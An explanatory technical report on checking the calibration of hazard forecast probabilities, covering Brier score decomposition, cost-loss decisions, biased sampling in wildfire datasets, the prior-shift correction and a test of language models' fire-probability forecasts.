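# Calibration of hazard forecasts: how to check predicted probabilities, and whether uncertainty-aware models deliver them

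## What a calibrated forecast probability is, and why it matters for decisions

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, as a number between 0 and 1. For example, it might give a 30% chance of damaging wind in a district tomorrow, or a 2% chance of a large fire in one square of a map this week. Weather services, fire agencies and flood centres publish these forecasts, and researchers also produce them with machine learning. People use them to decide whether to spend money on protection before they know if the hazard will arrive.

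A forecast is calibrated if events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, events it gives a 2% chance happen about 2% of the time, and so on for every probability it contains. Meteorologists call this property reliability. It lets people who use the forecast take its probabilities at face value.

A single forecast can't show whether it has this property. If damaging wind arrives after a 30% forecast, the forecast was neither right nor wrong. A check needs many cases, where a case is one forecast paired with one outcome, such as one map cell on one day. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, put the definition formally. Let X be the stated probability and let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecast is calibrated if

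P(Y = 1 | X = p) = p

for every value p that the forecaster uses. The vertical bar means "given that", and it makes the definition much stricter than a correct average. Suppose a forecaster says 0.2 on half of all days and 0.4 on the other half, and the wind arrives on 30% of the days in each half. The average forecast, 0.3, is exactly right, but neither of the two statements is.

### Calibration, discrimination and sharpness

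Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In an invented example, three forecasters, Ada, Ben and Cora, each give a probability of damaging wind in the same district on the same 1,000 days. Damaging wind occurs on 100 of those days, so the base rate (the fraction of all cases in which the event happens) is 0.10.

| Forecaster | Stated probability | Days | Days with damaging wind | Observed frequency |
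|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.10 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 |
| Ben | 0.15 | 800 | 40 | 0.05 |
| Ben | 0.60 | 200 | 60 | 0.30 |
| Cora | 0.05 | 800 | 40 | 0.05 |
| Cora | 0.30 | 200 | 60 | 0.30 |

Ada forecasts the base rate every day, so her forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't show which days are riskier. Ben identifies 200 days on which the wind is six times as frequent as on the rest, but he overstates the probability every day. Cora groups the days as Ben does and gives each group the correct probability.

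Ben and Cora have discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it does not. Ada lacks it. A common measure is the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen day with the event had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen day without it, counting ties as half. Ada gets 0.5, the value for guessing. Ben and Cora both get 0.72 because they rank the days in the same order. As Dimitriadis and colleagues point out, changing the forecasts does not change the curve if their order stays the same. A study that reports only this area therefore does not show whether its forecasts are calibrated.

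Sharpness is how far the forecast probabilities move from the long-run average towards 0 or 1. Ada's forecasts have no sharpness. Ben's 0.60 is the furthest from the average in the table, but the outcomes justify only half of that distance. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an expert group linked to the World Meteorological Organization, notes that sharpness is a property of the forecasts only, so a forecast can be sharp and wrong. Sharpness is useful only if the forecast is also calibrated.

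### The cost-loss rule

The practical case for calibration comes from a simple decision model that meteorologists have used for about a century. Someone can pay a cost C for protection, or go without it and suffer a preventable loss L if the event happens. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), derives the best rule. On occasions when the event's probability is q, protecting costs C every time. Not protecting costs L on a fraction q of those occasions, or qL on average. Protection is cheaper when C is less than qL, so each user should protect when the probability q exceeds their own ratio of cost to loss, C/L.

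Suppose a builder in the invented district can secure a site for $1,000 a day, and loses $8,000 if damaging wind hits the site on a day it is unsecured. Securing the site is worthwhile when the probability of damaging wind is above 1,000/8,000, or 0.125. If the builder follows Ada, whose forecast is always 0.10, they never secure the site and lose $800,000 over the 100 windy days. If they follow Cora, they secure it on the 200 days with a forecast of 0.30, which costs $200,000, and lose $320,000 on the 40 windy days among the rest, for a total of $520,000.

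Ben's forecasts lead to a different decision on 800 days. He says 0.15, which is above 0.125, so the builder spends $1,000 to secure the site. The wind actually comes on 5% of those days, so the expected loss from doing nothing is 0.05 × $8,000 = $400. The builder wastes $600 a day, or $480,000 over the 800 days. The total bill is $1,000,000, nearly twice the bill with Cora. Ben can sort days by risk and Ada knows nothing about individual days, but a builder who believes Ben's probabilities still pays more than one who uses Ada's.

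An error in a probability changes a decision only when the user's ratio lies between the stated probability and the observed frequency. For Ben's forecasts, those ratios run from 0.05 to 0.15 and from 0.30 to 0.60. With a ratio of 0.20, the builder would therefore secure the site on the same 200 days whether the forecasts came from Ben or from Cora.

The low end of the scale is therefore especially important for hazards, where protection usually costs little compared with the damage. The few cost-loss ratios Richardson could collect from earlier studies were all small: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. Such users can make the wrong decision if a stated 5% is really 1%, but it hardly matters to them if a stated 80% is really 60%, because both are well above their ratios.

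One reason not to rely too heavily on the rule is that a user with a long enough record can do without calibration. *Decision-Making from Probability Forecasts using Calculations of Forecast Value* describes a method that uses past forecasts and outcomes to find the probability threshold that would have saved a given user the most money. It tests the method on ECMWF forecasts and argues that it removes any need to calibrate. The method would work in the invented record, where the builder would find that acting only on Ben's 0.60 days gives the same $520,000 as following Cora. But the builder needs the archive, has to repeat the calculation if costs change, and has to start again when the forecasting system changes. Calibrating the forecasts once serves every user, including someone who is reading a public hazard map for the first time and has no archive.

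The other reason is that the rule minimises average expense, while people often buy protection against a ruinous year. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considered a month of daily warnings for a hazard that strikes on one day in 30, where protection costs a tenth of the loss. For the forecast skill he assumed, the average loss was smallest when the user accepted false alarms on 8% of the days without the hazard, but the loss in an unusually bad month was smallest at 23%. A user who fears a bad month should therefore act at a lower probability than C/L. Working out how much lower still requires calibrated probabilities.

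### The Brier score and its three parts

A forecaster whose pay or reputation depends on a score may learn to forecast for the score. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau saw this as a main obstacle to judging forecasts at all. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained of forecasters "hedging" or "playing the system", and proposed a measure that gives them no reason to. In its modern form, the Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded 1 or 0. Zero is perfect and lower is better. (Brier added up the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so his own figures are twice the modern ones.)

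Why does this remove the temptation? Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is q and considers stating x. The expected score is

q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x² = (x − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster's stated probability does not affect the last term. The first term is zero when x = q and positive otherwise, so forecasters expect the best score when they state the probability they believe. A score is proper if it always has this property, and strictly proper if, as here, any other stated probability has a worse expected score.

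Many reasonable-looking scores are not proper. One example is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. A forecaster who believes there is a 30% chance of an event and says so expects a score of 0.42, but one who says 0 expects 0.30. For any event with a probability below one half, forecasting 0 gives the best expected score, which makes this score especially harmful in hazard forecasting. The logarithmic score, which machine-learning researchers often use to train models, is proper. It also gives an infinite penalty when an event that was forecast as impossible happens.

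The Brier score mixes calibration and discrimination in one number, and in 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to separate them. Group the cases by stated probability. For each group k, let n be the number of cases, p the stated probability and o the observed frequency, with N cases in all and a base rate b. Then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty, where

- reliability = Σ n(p − o)² / N
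- resolution = Σ n(o − b)² / N
- uncertainty = b(1 − b)

The reliability term is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the observed frequency in each group, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution measures how far the groups' observed frequencies lie from the base rate, and a high value is good. Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens, and is largest when it happens half the time.

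For Ben, the reliability term is 0.8 × (0.15 − 0.05)² + 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.30)² = 0.008 + 0.018 = 0.026. His resolution is 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.10)² + 0.2 × (0.30 − 0.10)² = 0.002 + 0.008 = 0.010. The table below shows the results of the same calculations for the others, along with the builder's bill.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Builder's expense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
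| Ada | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.090 | $800,000 |
| Ben | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.106 | $1,000,000 |
| Cora | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.080 | $520,000 |

Ben scores worse than Ada because his reliability term is larger than the resolution he gains by sorting the days. Zhu and Ebert, forecast-verification specialists at the US and Australian weather research centres, explain that statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability but cannot improve resolution. Replacing Ben's 0.15 with 0.05 and his 0.60 with 0.30 gives Cora's forecasts. No such replacement can turn Ada's forecasts into Cora's, because Ada's do not separate higher-risk days from lower-risk ones.

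Real forecasts show the same trade-off between calibration and discrimination. Dimitriadis and colleagues applied a closely related split of the Brier score to day-ahead probabilities of solar flares for 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts were well calibrated, with a miscalibration term of 0.007, but their discrimination term was only 0.035. Trinity College Dublin's forecasts had a better discrimination term, 0.052, but a miscalibration term of 0.034, and their Brier score was worse, at 0.193 against 0.184. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's forecasts had the best calibration and discrimination of the three, and a Brier score of 0.144.

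Brier scores are not directly comparable across different events. If an event has a base rate of 1%, a forecaster who says 0.01 every day scores 0.0099, which is better than Cora's 0.080 even though the forecast does nothing to distinguish riskier days from safer ones. Forecasters therefore often report the Brier skill score, which is the proportional improvement over always stating the base rate. Cora's skill score is 0.11 and Ben's is −0.18.

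Even the skill score can mislead about hazards. Richardson notes that it equals the overall value of the forecasts to users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but real users' ratios seem to cluster near 0. ECMWF forecasts of more than 20 mm of rain in a day, made five days ahead in the winter of 2001–02, had a skill score of only 0.06. The users whose ratios best suited those forecasts could still have had around 60% of the saving from perfect forecasts, provided each chose the best probability threshold for acting.

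### Where the probability comes from

Brier's forecasters wrote down their own judgement. Most hazard probabilities now come out of a computer, by one of two routes.

The older way to produce a forecast probability is with an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same time whose spread expresses the uncertainty. A weather centre runs its model many times from slightly different starting conditions and counts the runs that predict the event. If 15 of 50 runs bring damaging wind to the district, the probability is 15/50, or 0.30. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, apply the cost-loss rule directly to this probability. If protection costs a tenth of the loss, the rule is to act when the ensemble probability exceeds 0.1.

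The count is a true probability only if the real weather behaves like one more member of the set. If all the members share a fault, or resemble each other too closely, a count of 15 out of 50 will not mean a 30% chance. Counting is also coarse, since ten members cannot give any probability between 0 and 0.1, where most of the cost-loss ratios above lie. In idealised calculations with a perfectly reliable ensemble, Richardson found that forecasts of an event with a frequency of 1% could benefit from ensembles of several hundred members, if most users had low cost-loss ratios.

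The newer method uses a neural network trained on past cases. The network computes a single number z, which can take any value, from inputs such as temperature, wind and soil moisture. A fixed formula, the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then converts z to a number between 0 and 1. A z of 0 becomes 0.50, and a z of −0.85 becomes 0.30. The formula guarantees that the output is in the range of a probability, but not that it is calibrated.

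Training might make the network's output a good probability, because it adjusts the network to get a low score on past cases, and the usual scores are proper. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) explains that a model that minimises a proper score is perfectly calibrated if the data are unlimited. With limited data, the network can fit the peculiarities of its training cases, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes how this leads to overconfidence. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, it can lower the score further only by pushing its probabilities closer to 0 and 1. The network makes more mistakes on new cases, so its probabilities for them are too extreme.

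Some researchers respond by building models that estimate their own uncertainty, which this report calls uncertainty-aware models. For example, a Bayesian neural network returns a distribution over possible outputs instead of a single output. Another approach trains several networks separately and measures how much they disagree. Designers often distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the events themselves. Someone deciding whether to evacuate a campsite still needs one probability of fire, which usually comes from averaging over the distribution or the networks. That average may or may not be calibrated, because "uncertainty-aware" describes how a model was built, not how closely its probabilities matched what happened.

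### From rain forecasts to neural networks

The practice of comparing stated probabilities with observed frequencies dates back to the 1950 paper that introduced the Brier score. In it, Brier included a small table of 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time. Brier concluded that they had some ability to tell wet periods from dry ones but should adjust their scale, and the same is true of Ben.

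The US National Weather Service began including rain probabilities in its public forecasts nationwide in 1965, which gave its forecasters steady practice. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) reviewed results from daily forecasting programmes and experiments, and found that forecasters could state such probabilities reliably. Later writers trace the reliability diagram, which plots observed frequency against forecast probability, to their 1977 work.

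Machine-learning researchers began studying calibration later. A 2005 study found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities for yes-or-no questions. In 2017, Guo and colleagues reported that this no longer held for the much larger networks of their day. On a range of image and text datasets, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy was typically 4 to 10 percentage points, and the networks tended to be overconfident.

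Later work found exceptions to that pattern. Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image classifiers and found that several recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the 2017 models. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, then found that still newer models were underconfident on images like those they had trained on, and that the designs best calibrated on medical images were not the ones that results on standard image collections would suggest. All three studies concern research models that classify pictures or text, and they mostly measure confidence in the class the model rates most likely. For a rare hazard, that class is nearly always "no event", so these results are a reason to check the forecast probability of a fire or flood, but they don't show whether it is calibrated.

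## Choosing the event, the cases and the record of what happened

Checking forecast probabilities against outcomes requires first deciding what counts as the event, which forecasts to test and which record of outcomes to trust. A poor choice can make forecasts look better or worse than they are. The risk is greatest for rare events, because researchers usually train hazard models, and often test them, on samples in which the event is far more common than in the area being mapped. A probability that is right for the sample can be hundreds of thousands of times too high for that area.

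### The event, the cell and the time window

"A 30% chance of fire" means little without an area, a period and a minimum size. Two research projects define these differently. *Mesogeos* (2023) introduced a dataset that divides the Mediterranean region into cells of 1 km by 1 km, with daily records for each cell from 2006 to 2022. Its event is the start of a fire that eventually burns at least 30 hectares. Lauwerier, Vieloszynski and colleagues (2026) planned drone patrols over Québec in *Quantum-Assisted Optimization Guided by Machine-Learned Risk Maps for Aerial Surveillance Routing*. Their cells measure 0.25 degrees each way, or roughly 28 km by 18 km, and their event is any recorded wildfire in the cell on the next day.

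Mesogeos contains 8,574 such fires in 47.8 billion cell-days (one cell on one day), so its base rate is about 1.8 in 10 million. In Québec, a fire followed in 5,486 of 4,560,732 cases, or 0.12%. (The paper gives 0.0012%, which is a hundred times too small.) The Québec rate is nearly 7,000 times as high, so a probability of 0.1% would be unremarkable there but extreme in Mesogeos. Québec's larger cells explain a factor of about 500. The rest arises because the Québec project sets no minimum fire size and covers only March to December, while the Mesogeos total includes cells at sea.

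The event also has to match what users want to know. A 3,000-hectare fire covers about 30 Mesogeos cells but counts as an event only in the cell where it started. Someone who lives a few kilometres away wants to know the chance that a fire will reach their house, which is larger than the chance that one will start in their cell.

A quick way to check any map of this kind is to add up the probabilities of all its cells, which gives the number of events the forecaster expects that day. Mesogeos has about 7.7 million cells and an average of 1.4 large fires a day, so the probabilities in a calibrated map should add up to about 1.4 on an average day.

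### Forecasts as issued and forecasts rerun later

An archive of forecasts as issued contains the probabilities that people received, including the effects of late data, outages and model changes. It is therefore the right place to check whether the public could have trusted a service. But a system may change before it has produced enough cases of a rare event, so researchers also run a current model on past dates to get many cases from one unchanging system. This rerun is a fair test only if the model uses no information that a forecaster would have lacked on the day.

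Both wildfire projects use weather data from a reanalysis, which reconstructs past conditions from a weather model and observations, including those that arrived late. A fire agency forecasting for tomorrow has only the observations that have arrived so far. A model that is well calibrated on reanalysis data could therefore be less well calibrated in operation.

Test cases must also be separate from training cases. If researchers split the rows of a table at random, neighbouring cells from the same hot afternoon end up in both sets, and a model can score well on the test because it has already trained on data from that afternoon. Mesogeos avoids this by splitting the data by whole years, using 2006 to 2019 for training, 2020 for tuning, and 2021 and 2022 for testing.

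Holding out years also shows whether forecasts stay calibrated when the base rate changes. In Québec, fires followed in 0.117% of cases from 2010 to 2020 and in 0.151% of cases in 2021. Forecasts that matched the earlier rate on average would have been more than a fifth too low in 2021, unless the model could predict the increase from the weather.

A model meant for new places also needs to be tested on regions held out of training. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (Kondylatos, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2025) covers Bayesian neural networks trained on Mesogeos. It shows that temperature and humidity differ between Spain, Italy, France and Greece, for both fire and non-fire cells. The standard Mesogeos split holds out no country, so a good result on it is weak evidence of how a model would perform in a country outside the dataset.

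### Which record counts as the truth

The outcomes used in a calibration check come from records that contain errors. For example, satellites can miss fires under cloud or between passes, and remote fires may go unreported.

Events missing from the record make forecasts look too high. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 30% chance of fire on many days, but the record contains only 70% of the fires. The recorded frequency will be 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.21, so the forecaster will seem to overstate the risk by about 43%. If the record is complete near towns and patchy in the mountains, the forecasts will look calibrated near towns and too high in the mountains, even though they are equally well calibrated in both.

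For rare events, false entries can do as much damage. Suppose a satellite system wrongly records a large fire in one cell-day out of 10 million. The true rate in Mesogeos is 1.8 in 10 million, so more than a third of the recorded fires would be false. The same error rate would make no visible difference for an event that happens on one day in ten.

Instrument faults can also go unnoticed. *AI4Fire* (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models on wildfire tasks, reports one in a public set of questions about drone images. The set labels each image by its highest temperature, with 200 °C as the threshold for fire. In 67 images that the original collection filed as fire, the recorded maximum was exactly 187.424 °C, which suggests that higher readings were cut off. The question set therefore labels all 67 as smouldering or free of fire, although a visual check confirmed smoke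 plumes and burning lines. Although these labels describe images rather than forecast outcomes, a forecaster scored against records from such a sensor would be marked wrong for predicting real fires.

Where two records overlap, comparing them gives a rough estimate of how many events each one misses. Evaluators can then repeat the check with each record. For rain and wind, the same forecasts can be too high against one reference dataset and too low against another.

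### Warnings that prevent the event

Suppose a service gives a 30% chance of a large fire in a district on each of 100 days. Its warnings lead the authorities to ban campfires and station crews nearby. Without these measures there would have been 30 fires, but with them there are 20. The record shows a frequency of 20%, so the forecasts look too high.

Whether the forecasts were too high depends on how the event is defined. They were calibrated for "a fire if nobody responds" but too high for "a fire given the usual response". The cost-loss rule requires the probability of a fire if nobody responds, because it compares the cost of protection with what would happen without it. If the service lowers its forecasts to 20% to match the record, the authorities may relax the measures, and the fires will return.

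For many hazards, forecasters can avoid the problem by predicting something that no warning can change, such as wind speed, rainfall or ground shaking, rather than the resulting damage. Wildfire is harder because people start many fires and put most of them out. A fire that crews stop at 5 hectares does not count as an event in Mesogeos, which has no record of firefighting. A smaller minimum size would add such fires to the record, but not the fires that a campfire ban prevented.

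With a log of warnings and responses, an analyst could compare days just below the warning threshold with days just above it. The forecast probabilities are nearly equal in both groups, so a sudden drop in fires above the threshold would suggest that the warnings were preventing some.

### Rare events and balanced samples

Mesogeos has more than 5 million cell-days without a large fire for every cell-day with one. A model trained on that mix could reach almost perfect accuracy by never predicting fire, and processing all 47.8 billion cases would take a huge amount of computation. Researchers therefore usually keep all the fires and only a small share of the non-fires. According to the review *Deep Learning for Wildfire Risk Prediction* (2024), many wildfire datasets have between one and two non-fires per fire.

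Modelers often choose the ratio for reasons unrelated to probabilities. For example, *Proof of Concept* (2026), which describes a prototype for predicting several kinds of wildfire risk, tried keeping proportions of the most common class from 0.05 to 1.0 and chose the one that gave the best overlap between predicted and actual classes. The ratio also sets the general level of the model's probabilities, which the overlap score does not test.

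Lauwerier and colleagues' drone project tested such a model on both a balanced sample and the real mix of cases. They trained it on 4,911 fires and 4,911 randomly chosen non-fires from 2010 to 2020, and flagged a cell when the model's output was at least 0.5. The balanced test used 575 fires and 575 non-fires from 2021, and the other test used every case from that year. On the balanced test, the model flagged 83% of the fires and 25% of the non-fires. The table applies those two rates to both tests. Precision is the share of flagged cases in which a fire followed.

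| Test on 2021 | Fires | Non-fires | Fires flagged | Non-fires flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 575 | 575 | 477 | 144 | 77% |
| All cases | 575 | 379,137 | 477 | 94,784 | 0.5% |

Lauwerier and colleagues report the 77% and say that precision fell to 0 (the 0.5%, rounded) on the full data. Their reported accuracy of 0.73 on the same data implies slightly more false alarms than the table shows and a precision of 0.46%. Either way, the model would flag about 350 of the map's 1,396 cells on a typical day, and fewer than two of those flagged would have a fire.

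The model is the same in both rows. A flagged cell is still about three times as likely to burn as an average one, which could help in planning a patrol. But anyone who took "77% precision" to mean a 77% chance of fire in a flagged cell would overestimate the chance by a factor of about 150.

### The prior-shift correction

If the only problem is that the sample contains too many events, a simple calculation called the prior-shift correction can correct the probabilities. "Prior" is the statistical term for a base rate. The calculation uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

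Let x be everything the model receives about a case, such as its temperature, wind and vegetation. Bayes' rule says

odds of fire given x = [P(x | fire) / P(x | no fire)] × prior odds of fire.

The bracket compares how common the conditions x are among fires and among non-fires. Suppose researchers discard non-fires at random. The non-fires that remain have the same mix of conditions as before, so the bracket does not change. Only the prior odds do. Writing the rule once for the sample and once for the real map, and dividing one by the other, removes the bracket and leaves

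true odds = model's odds × (true prior odds / sample prior odds).

The Québec table follows the same rule. The bracket for a flagged cell is 0.83/0.25 = 3.32. Multiplying it by the prior odds gives odds that correspond to a probability of 77% in the balanced test, where the prior odds are 1, and 0.5% in the full data, where they are 575/379,137.

Mesogeos is a more extreme case. Its standard forecasting sample has 8,574 fires and 17,148 non-fires, or 25,722 cases, so the sample prior odds are 1/2. Kondylatos and colleagues treat 25,722 as the number of fires and give the true ratio of fires to non-fires as 5 in 10 million. The correction then multiplies the odds by 0.0000005/0.5, or one millionth. A model output of 0.8 has odds of 4, so it becomes a probability of about 4 in a million per cell per day. Counting only the 8,574 fires gives a true ratio of 1.8 in 10 million, and the same output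 becomes about 1.4 in a million.

This probability is tiny because the cell and the period are small, but it is still eight times the average risk. If every cell in a district of 10,000 square kilometres had the same probability, the expected number of large fires there that day would be 0.014, compared with 8,000 from the uncorrected outputs. The corrected figure is high enough to justify protecting the whole district if doing so would cost 1% of the likely loss from a large fire.

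The correction keeps the cases in the same order, so it doesn't affect discrimination, but it can change decisions that combine several probabilities. Lauwerier and colleagues' software searches for the patrol routes with the largest total of model outputs, and they describe no correction for the balanced training sample. In an invented example, a route through two cells with outputs of 0.5 each would rank above a route through one cell with an output of 0.9. After correction to the 2010–2020 base rate, the two cells have a 0.12% chance of fire each and the single cell has a 1.05% chance, so the single-cell route has a total more than four times as large.

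### Where the correction goes wrong

The derivation needs non-fires that researchers picked without regard to their conditions. Mesogeos breaks this requirement in two ways. The researchers picked non-fires so that their land cover matched that of the fires, and they took them only from places at least 62 km from any fire that started on the same day. (Kondylatos and colleagues describe the distance as applying to any known ignition point, which would exclude much more land.)

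Matching by land cover removes real differences in risk from the sample. Suppose large fires start at a rate of 6 in 10 million in shrubland and 1 in 10 million in cropland. The sample contains about two non-fires per fire in both, so a model cannot learn that shrubland is more dangerous. A single correction for the whole region would then give cells with the same weather the same probability, which would be too low in shrubland and too high in cropland. Correcting each type of land with its own base rate would fix this. It would also leave out the sea, which has no fires but counts towards the 47.8 billion cell-days. If half the cells were sea, the base rate on land would be twice the figure above, and the corrected probability would also double.

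The distance rule is harder to correct for. A circle with a radius of 62 km contains about 12,000 cells, so the circles around all 8,574 fires cover at most 0.2% of the cell-days in Mesogeos. But these are the hot, dry and windy places where a fire could easily have started and did not. Suppose the worst fire weather occurs on 0.4% of all cell-days, and half of them are inside the circles. The sampled non-fires would have this weather half as often as they should, and the corrected probability on the worst days would be about twice the true one.

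Other datasets choose their non-fires differently. *CanadaFireSat* (2025) notes that a common strategy is to take them from places that burned at some time during the study. Its own non-fires are spread evenly over the values of the Fire Weather Index, a Canadian weather-based rating of fire danger. It also has a second, harder test set in which fires differ from non-fires mainly in whether something ignited.

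Any of these rules can suit a test of discrimination. For a test of calibration, researchers also need to publish each case's chance of entering the sample, so that an analyst can weight each case by one divided by that chance. With purely random selection, for example, each Mesogeos non-fire would represent about 2.8 million cell-days. Weighting cannot account for cases that had no chance of selection, such as those inside the 62 km circles.

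Even with random selection, the correction greatly magnifies small errors in outputs near 1. Outputs of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by less than one percentage point, so replacing one with the other would barely change the result of a calibration check on the balanced sample. But their odds are 99 and 999, so the corrected probabilities differ by about a factor of ten.

This may be why the correction can fail in practice. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) applied it to random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, after training the forests on samples with some of the non-events removed. The corrected probabilities were poorly calibrated, and averaging them gave the wrong base rate. That estimate depended on the number of input variables available at each split, because a larger number makes a forest's outputs more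 extreme.

A safer approach is to train on a balanced sample but test on all the data. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026) does this for a model that finds burning pixels in satellite images. Its training batches contain extra fire, but its main test covers every valid pixel, with fires as rare as they would be in operation. The paper measures discrimination for a detection model, but the same approach would work for checking a forecast's calibration. For Mesogeos, it would mean running the forecast model on all 7.7 million cells for each day of a held-out period.

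### Synthetic events

Some researchers add events to the sample instead of removing non-events. The best-known method is SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique. It takes a real event, picks one of the five events most similar to it, and creates a new event at a random point between the two. Given a fire at 30 °C with a 20 km/h wind and another at 36 °C with a 40 km/h wind, it might create a third at 33 °C with a 30 km/h wind.

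*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) tested whether the prior-shift correction works after SMOTE. The study used five public datasets, none about hazards, and measured expected calibration error (ECE). ECE is the average gap between forecast probability and observed frequency across bins, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. For gradient boosting, a method that builds decision trees one after another, the ECE was 0.090 after SMOTE and 0.096 after the correction, a difference that was not statistically significant. Recalibration fitted to actual outcomes reduced it to 0.026.

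Liu hypothesises that synthetic events change the mix of conditions among events, so the bracket in Bayes' rule no longer cancels. There may also be a simpler reason, which is that SMOTE had raised the ECE of these models only from 0.082 to 0.089 in the main experiment, leaving little distortion to remove. A formula that assumes the model's probabilities fully reflect a 50% base rate will then push them too low.

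Removing non-events did far more damage in the same study, raising the average ECE over both kinds of model from 0.052 to 0.186. On the dataset with the rarest event, which had 70 non-events per event, the ECE rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes the 0.395 mainly to the small training set of about 50 cases, because a model trained on another sample of that size did equally badly. But that sample was also balanced, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the small size from the effect of the wrong base rate. The forecasts were far above the observed frequencies, which is what a wrong base rate would produce.

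Hazard data are far more unbalanced than any data in this study, so the effects may differ in size for hazard forecasts, but there is wider evidence for their direction. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, a review of research on the method, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) concluded that independent studies find that resampling damages calibration.

### Language models and an unstated base rate

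A language model is not trained on a sample of fires and non-fires in the usual sense, but its probabilities still imply a base rate. Zhao and colleagues gave six models the weather and land data for 386 cases from the held-out Mesogeos years and asked for the probability of a large fire. Fires made up 33.9% of the cases, but the prompts did not include this figure. They prompted each model once with the case data alone and once with monthly climate averages added.

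The ECE of these twelve runs ranged from 0.119 to 0.326. A forecast that gave the average fire frequency for the calendar month had an ECE of 0.037. When the researchers repeated the test with one extra line stating the 33.9% rate, the ECE range of the four proprietary models fell from 0.119–0.279 to 0.025–0.148. The table shows the runs without the climate averages.

| Forecast | Average probability, rate not stated | Average probability, rate stated | ECE, rate not stated | ECE, rate stated |
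|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.060 | 0.316 | 0.279 | 0.025 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.117 | 0.267 | 0.222 | 0.087 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.187 | 0.305 | 0.154 | 0.068 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.195 | 0.270 | 0.169 | 0.148 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.200 | 0.367 | 0.218 | 0.131 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.598 | 0.610 | 0.326 | 0.305 |

For GPT-6 Astra and the two Claude models, almost all of the error came from a wrong average forecast. GPT-6 Astra's average forecast was 0.060 and the fire frequency was 0.339, a gap of 0.279, which equals its ECE. The two open-weight models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-VL, had other problems. Qwen3-VL hardly changed its answers when the prompt stated the rate.

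The monthly average had an advantage at first because it was calculated from earlier years of the same balanced sample, so it already reflected the base rate of about a third. Once the language models were also given that rate, no proprietary model had a detectably worse Brier score than the monthly average, but both open-weight models still did. Conventional models trained on 19,504 Mesogeos cases had Brier scores between 0.108 and 0.147, better than the best language model's 0.164.

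The prior-shift correction worked about as well as stating the rate. When the researchers multiplied the odds in each run by one constant, chosen so that the average forecast matched 33.9%, the proprietary models' ECE fell to between 0.050 and 0.116. The correction cannot change a forecast of exactly 0, because zero odds multiplied by any constant are still zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro forecast 0 for 44 cases in its run without the climate averages, and 6 of them had fires.

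None of this shows that a language model would be calibrated on a real fire map. Zhao and colleagues note that their correction uses the sample's own rate, which an operational forecaster would not know. GPT-6 Astra's average forecast of 0.060 was too low for the sample, but it is more than 300,000 times the base rate in the whole of Mesogeos, so similar forecasts for every cell on a map would be far too high.

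### Inputs that give away the outcome

While preparing this test, Zhao and colleagues found that the public Mesogeos files include a burned-area column that shows which cases are fires. In the test years, it is above zero for every fire and for no non-fire. A model that used this column could give every fire a probability of 1 and every non-fire a probability of 0. Its ECE and Brier score would be perfect, but it would be useless for forecasting because burned area isn't known before a fire. Two other columns also identify some of the fires. On the last day of the input period, at least one of them is above zero for many of the fires and for none of the non-fires.

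The researchers say this does not show any published evaluation to be wrong. The three model configurations released with Mesogeos list their inputs and leave these columns out. Anyone who downloads the files and trains a model on every column is at risk. Testing each column on its own before training would expose a leak as obvious as this one.

Resampling can cause a less obvious leak. If researchers run SMOTE on a whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets, some synthetic training cases will lie between real events that end up in the test set. The test set will also contain synthetic events, so its base rate will be artificial. From a random sample of 300 published applications of SMOTE, Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% resample before splitting. Calibration results from such a study don't show how well the predicted probabilities would match the event's real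 frequency in new cases.

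## Drawing a reliability diagram and allowing for chance

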